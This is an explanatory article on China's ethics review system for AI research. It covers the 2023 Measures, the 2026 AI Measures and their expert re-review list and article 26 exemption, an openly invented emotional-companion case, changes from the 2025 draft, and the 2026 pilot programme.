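Two other entries may also involve AI. One covers human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and the other covers clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces. The rest of the list is biology. The two entries specifically about AI show that the government was most worried about political influence and physical harm. The lender's credit model would probably not need re-review, although it could seriously harm people it wrongly rejects.

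After the organisation's committee approves a listed project, the organisation applies to the responsible ministry or provincial department for expert re-review. That authority appoints at least five experts, none of whom may re-examine a decision by their own committee. They consider whether the original committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion. The authority normally replies within 30 days, and the original committee bases its final decision on that opinion. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months. A project can skip re-review if it already needs a government permit that includes ethical requirements.

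Article 47 lists the violations: starting work without the required approval, going beyond its scope, obtaining it by fraud, obstructing a review, and running a listed project without re-review. Committee members can also be liable, for example if they help falsify documents or neglect their duties. The 2023 Measures set no fines of their own, so the authorities have to find a penalty in another law or regulation, and a breach that no other law covers may be hard to punish.

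The organisation is the first to investigate most violations. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, a higher authority investigates instead. For a private company, this will often be the provincial science department. Anyone may report a violation, but an outsider is unlikely to know that a company has skipped a review.

Article 54 lets ministries make special rules for their own fields. The industry ministry and other departments did this for AI in March 2026, as CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* describes.

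### How widely to require review

In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), the law scholar Zhao Jingwu argued that ethics review in China is often a formality and that the system has difficulty controlling the ethical risks of AI. He attributed this to confusion about what the review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure unclear. In his view, ethics review applies social norms that are not compulsory in themselves, so its result is a judgement about whether a project is reasonable and should not be confused with a finding that it is lawful.

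Zhou Weijia and colleagues described how a review becomes a formality. Grant applications have strict deadlines, so many ethics committees stamp the paperwork without really examining it, and some projects get no proper review even after the money arrives.

Zhao wanted to require review committees only for research in sensitive fields. He would separate them from general ethics committees, whereas the 2023 Measures combine the two under the name "ethics (review) committee". Regulators would use the review result and a security assessment to decide what further measures a project needs. He saw three situations for AI review: new ways of using the technology, activities with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of large technology companies that act as gatekeepers.

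Article 4 already requires committees only for sensitive research, so the limit on compulsory committees would change less than it seems to. Separating the two kinds of committee would be a bigger change, since a company could keep a body for advice and training without claiming it was qualified to judge projects. But Zhao's approach depends even more than the present rules on a clear definition of "sensitive".

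There is a good case for reviewing more. Zhou Weijia and colleagues welcomed the wide scope of the 2023 Measures and pointed to AI fraud, face-swapping and algorithms that charge loyal customers higher prices. They reported that ethics review was almost non-existent at most companies in AI and other new fields, and that some organisations knowingly avoided their obligations. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance went further in *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022), arguing that ethics should bind every organisation and individual in science and technology, throughout development and use. The spread of AI through daily life strengthens this argument. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) cited discrimination, deepfakes and autonomous decisions as reasons for oversight.

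These positions can be reconciled, because a rule can require review of many projects without requiring every developer to run a committee. Zhou Weijia and colleagues suggested that provinces set up regional committees for small research institutes, and said that small companies had similar difficulties. Shared committees would probably do better work than hundreds of inexperienced ones if they had enough staff.

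High-risk projects would still have to be identified. Zhou Weijia and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report them, since some evade scrutiny and others report late or not at all. Yet the process under the 2023 Measures begins with the researchers' own risk assessment, so a developer who wrongly rates a project as harmless may never have to submit it for review.

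## The 2026 measures for reviewing AI projects

The industry ministry and nine other departments issued the 2026 AI Measures, which are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day. The ministry announced them only on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), so they were probably in force for two weeks before most developers could read them.

The ministry's science and technology department explained the new rules in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The 2023 Measures still set the common procedure and apply to anything the new rules don't cover. The 2026 AI Measures adapt the scope, the application documents, the points of review and the simplified procedure to AI.

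### From application to follow-up

The 2026 AI Measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks. The 2023 Measures named several kinds of risk, such as those to health and public order, and the 2026 AI Measures add risks to human dignity.

As in other fields, the project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee with a plan and a risk assessment. For an AI project, the plan must explain how the algorithm works, how the developers will test the system, and who is likely to use the finished product. The leader also submits a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

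The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If documents are missing, it must list all of them at once. The Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures sets no deadline for this step, and the committee's 30 days start only when it accepts the application, so it can delay an application by weeks without breaking the rules.

The general procedure still requires a meeting of at least five members, who must include people with backgrounds in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. The committee can invite outside advisers, who have no vote. The members examine six matters.

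| Matter | Main questions for the committee |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value? Do its benefits justify its risks? |
| Fairness | Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable? Do the developers guard against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms? |
| Control and reliability | Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference? Can users direct it and intervene? Are there plans for monitoring and emergencies? |
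| Transparency | Do the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? Do they use effective techniques to make it easier to explain? |
| Accountability | Do logs record enough to trace each stage? Are the staff qualified? |
| Privacy | Do the developers adequately protect private data when they collect, store, process and use them? |

Many of these questions are about whether something is "reasonable" or "sufficient", and two competent committees could answer them differently. According to *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026), Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, wanted developers to turn ethical principles into measurable technical indicators. That would help most with fairness and reliability, which engineers can partly test, but it is hard to see what indicator would settle whether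 a project has social value.

The committee still has 30 days to decide, counted as calendar days, but approval with changes is no longer a listed outcome. Under the Chinese wording, a revised project must come back to the committee, although the unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes "approval after modification". The committee can extend the deadline in complex cases but must state the new one.

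A developer who objects to a decision has three working days to appeal, and can still appeal only to the committee that made it. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it makes a new decision within seven working days. Three days is very little time to respond to a refusal that may rest on a technical disagreement about the model.

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the committee follows up at least every 12 months, as under the 2023 Measures. When several organisations work on one project, they can recognise each other's reviews. The medical ethicist Liu Junrong warned in 张帆's *AI与伦理* (2026) that mutual recognition must not mean that nobody reviews the project. Liu was talking about medicine, but a company with a strict committee could similarly rely on a partner's more lenient one.

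### The simplified and emergency routes

The simplified procedure works as it does under the 2023 Measures. As few as two committee members can review low-risk projects, small changes, and follow-ups of projects that have not changed much. Much routine AI work will probably be reviewed this way, since a full meeting for every minor model update would overwhelm most committees.

The 72-hour target for reviewing projects in emergencies, such as a major public incident, also remains. An AI tool for tracking an epidemic, for example, might qualify for emergency review. Each committee must write its own emergency procedure in advance. If a project needs expert re-review, the committee has 36 hours for its review, which presumably leaves 36 hours for the experts.

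### Expert re-review and the article 26 exemption

The AI list repeats three of the seven entries on the 2023 list: human-machine fusion systems with strong effects on people, algorithmic systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for risky settings. The industry and science ministries, together with other departments, can change the AI list.

Which department organises the re-review depends on the applicant. Centrally owned state companies, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under a central body, apply to the responsible national department. All other applicants, including nearly all private companies, apply to the department that the provincial government has chosen. The panel's task, its 30-day limit and the follow-up every six months are the same as under the 2023 Measures. If the risks change substantially, the project must go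 through both reviews again.

Article 26 exempts some projects from expert review if the government already requires registration, filing or a licence in areas such as deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), algorithmic recommendation and generative AI services. The existing procedure must also treat compliance with ethical requirements as a condition of approval or as part of what it regulates. In its explanation, the ministry presents the exemption as a way to lighten the burden on companies.

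This could be a large exemption for generative AI. Many public chatbots and image generators fall under filing rules, and Geopolitechs describes China's earlier rules as closely linking ethical compliance with algorithm filing and security assessment. If regulators accept such filings as sufficient, expert re-review may mostly concern other systems, such as autonomous machines and devices that work closely with the body. Fewer companies will qualify if regulators require a separate, explicit ethics check within the filing. The 2026 AI Measures do not specify which procedures count or who confirms that a project is exempt.

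Timing is also a problem, because the rules on generative AI mainly regulate services for users, whereas ethics review should take place before development begins. A company may therefore have to decide whether it can skip expert re-review long before it has anything to file. If it runs a listed project without re-review, it violates the 2023 Measures.

The exemption makes sense if the other regulator examines the ethical questions, since a second review would then waste time. But a filing that focuses on illegal content could easily miss emotional dependence, in which case only the developer's own committee would have considered it. Geopolitechs says that companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles contains that requirement.

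### An invented case: an emotional companion

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop a voice companion for adults who live alone. The user wears a wristband that measures heart rate, and the system changes its tone according to the user's mood. The company and dates in this example are invented, but the market exists. Soul App, a social platform, set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026).

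The Hangzhou company must first decide whether its product is on the list. The first entry covers only "human-machine fusion" systems that strongly affect emotions, and the 2026 AI Measures do not define "human-machine fusion". An ordinary chat application might fall outside the term, but a system that continuously reads and responds to the body is harder to exclude, so the committee treats the project as listed.

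The committee would ask whether the companion relieves loneliness or replaces the few human contacts a user still has. It would also ask what the system does when someone talks about suicide, whether the training data includes older people and speakers of dialects, and whether users can switch off the mood sensing. Two of the six matters conflict here, because detailed logs would help to establish why the system gave harmful advice but would also contain some of users' most private conversations. The committee might accept short-term storage with strict limits on access.

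It could also borrow from the ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots, which the AI Ethics Subcommittee wrote and the science ministry published on 30 November 2026. The state broadcaster's report, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), summarises the passage on long-term companionship. Developers should assess emotional attachment, dependence and how hard it is to leave, and should include a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment. The Hangzhou product is not a robot, so the guidelines do not directly apply, but a company that sells monthly subscriptions has the same incentive to prolong use and strengthen attachment.

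The table counts calendar days from the day the committee accepts the application. It assumes both bodies use their full 30 days, the company takes three days to prepare its second application, and the committee takes two days to make its final decision.

| Step | With expert re-review | If article 26 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the application | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Committee finishes its review | Day 30 | Day 30, final approval |
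| Company applies to the provincial department | Day 33 | No application |
| Department returns the experts' opinion | Day 63 | No opinion |
| Committee makes its final decision | Day 65 | Already made |
| Follow-up due, six months after the decision | About day 248 | About day 213 |

Article 26 waives only the re-review, which would save this company 35 days. The company would still need the first review, and the six-month interval also appears to remain, because it applies to every project on the list.

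A request for changes would affect the approval date more than the exemption would. If the committee sent the project back on day 30, the company revised it in 20 days and the committee took another 30 to review it, approval would come on day 80 even with the article 26 exemption. With expert review, it would come on day 115.

### Service centres and supervisors

Under the 2023 Measures, developers without a suitable committee of their own had to commission another organisation's. They now apply to a service centre, which a province or national department may establish within an existing institution. The centre needs capable full-time staff and must register and report every year, as committees do. Where such centres exist, review should be more specialised.

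A centre can carry out a first review or, on behalf of the authorities, an expert re-review, but it cannot do both for the same project. If a centre had examined the Hangzhou companion in place of a company committee, the province would have to find someone else to do the re-review. A centre can also sell consulting and training, and no article stops it from helping a company write an application and then reviewing it. A province could prohibit this in its own rules.

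The science ministry guides ethics oversight in all fields of research. The industry ministry, working with other departments, is responsible for AI ethics and coordinates emergency reviews. Other departments supervise their own sectors and provinces supervise their own territory, so an AI project in a hospital may also fall under the health authorities. The science ministry shares the AI entries in the national register with the other departments.

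The measures do not create a national AI ethics committee, and no single national body approves AI projects. The committees belong to individual organisations, the centres serve whoever commissions them, and a re-review panel examines particular projects. The ministries write the list and supervise the system. The 37 articles do not mention the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission or its AI subcommittee, and they give Wei's expert committee no role.

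### What changed after the August 2025 draft

The industry ministry published a draft on 7 August 2025 and took comments until 22 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation*. The draft already contained the procedure, the deadlines, the list and article 26. The most important change concerns who must set up a committee.

In CSET's translation of the draft, the duty to set up an ethics committee fell on organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", meaning those with the means to run one. The final text refers instead to article 4 of the 2023 Measures, under which the duty depends on whether an organisation's AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. A poor start-up doing sensitive work can therefore no longer use a lack of means as an excuse, as it could have under the draft, and a rich company doing harmless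 research is less likely to need a committee. This is a better test because a lack of money does not make a project safer, but it brings back the undefined word "sensitive". Geopolitechs' commentary says that every company developing AI must have a committee, which overlooks the limit in article 4.

The draft had five headings for review, none of them about privacy. The final text adds privacy and moves human well-being from last to first. Adding privacy matters a great deal for a product like the Hangzhou companion, which depends on intimate data.

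Developers also have less to cover when they apply for review. Under the draft, they had to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only the expected application. A company that builds a voice-cloning tool for dubbing films could now describe the risks of dubbing and leave out fraud. A careful committee can still raise fraud itself, since it has to weigh the project's risks against its benefits.

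The draft let the authorities delegate re-review to a service centre, even the one that had done the first review. The final text rules that out. It also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as sources of penalties, where the draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress. Provinces and departments may now write their own detailed rules, which the draft required them to do.

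### The 2026 pilot programme

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot programme to apply the rules. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that it began in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI industry, and lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the reasons for the programme. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province was to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan by 20 May, and the pilot would run from 1 June to 30 November.

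The provinces were to refine their review rules. The cities were to help organisations set up committees and explore building service centres. They also had to try out the review procedure on real projects and turn what worked into technical standards, aiming for more than five. Other tasks were to build a database of ethical risk cases and a network for sharing warnings. The ministry would check progress every month and provide training materials and courses.

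Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews during the six months. Three reviews are enough to check whether the forms make sense and whether a panel can answer within 30 days, but far too few to learn how often experts overturn a committee's approval. The ministry promised publicity, favourable policies and funding to regions that did well. This may encourage cities to set up committees quickly, but it also gives them a reason to describe the results generously in their required summary reports.

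Vice-minister Xin Guobin said at a press conference on 26 August that the ministry was organising AI ethics review and services in "several cities", according to 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). He said that China had produced nearly 200 key AI standards, but that figure covers AI in general. He also mentioned an international action plan on AI ethics that the ministry had helped to launch in July. The plan calls on countries to cooperate and to manage risks by level, as Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026) reported. It does not deal with the review of particular projects in China.

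Neither that report nor the Beijing News account of the same press conference gives the number of ethics committees, service centres or reviewed projects. Neither these figures nor any city's summary report had appeared by 5 December 2026, five days after the pilot was due to end. It is therefore impossible to say how many AI projects have gone through the new procedure, or whether a committee has refused any.

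The quality of the reviews is also uncertain. In August, Liu said that institutions' ethics committees varied widely in ability, and that a committee without a specialist in the technology under review should at least hire an independent adviser. New companies' committees are unlikely to do better than those at hospitals with years of practice.

The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November, may improve training. The 2022 Opinions had called for such a society. Its plans include developing norms and standards, giving professional advice and providing training, according to Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026). The society is an academic association and does not approve projects.
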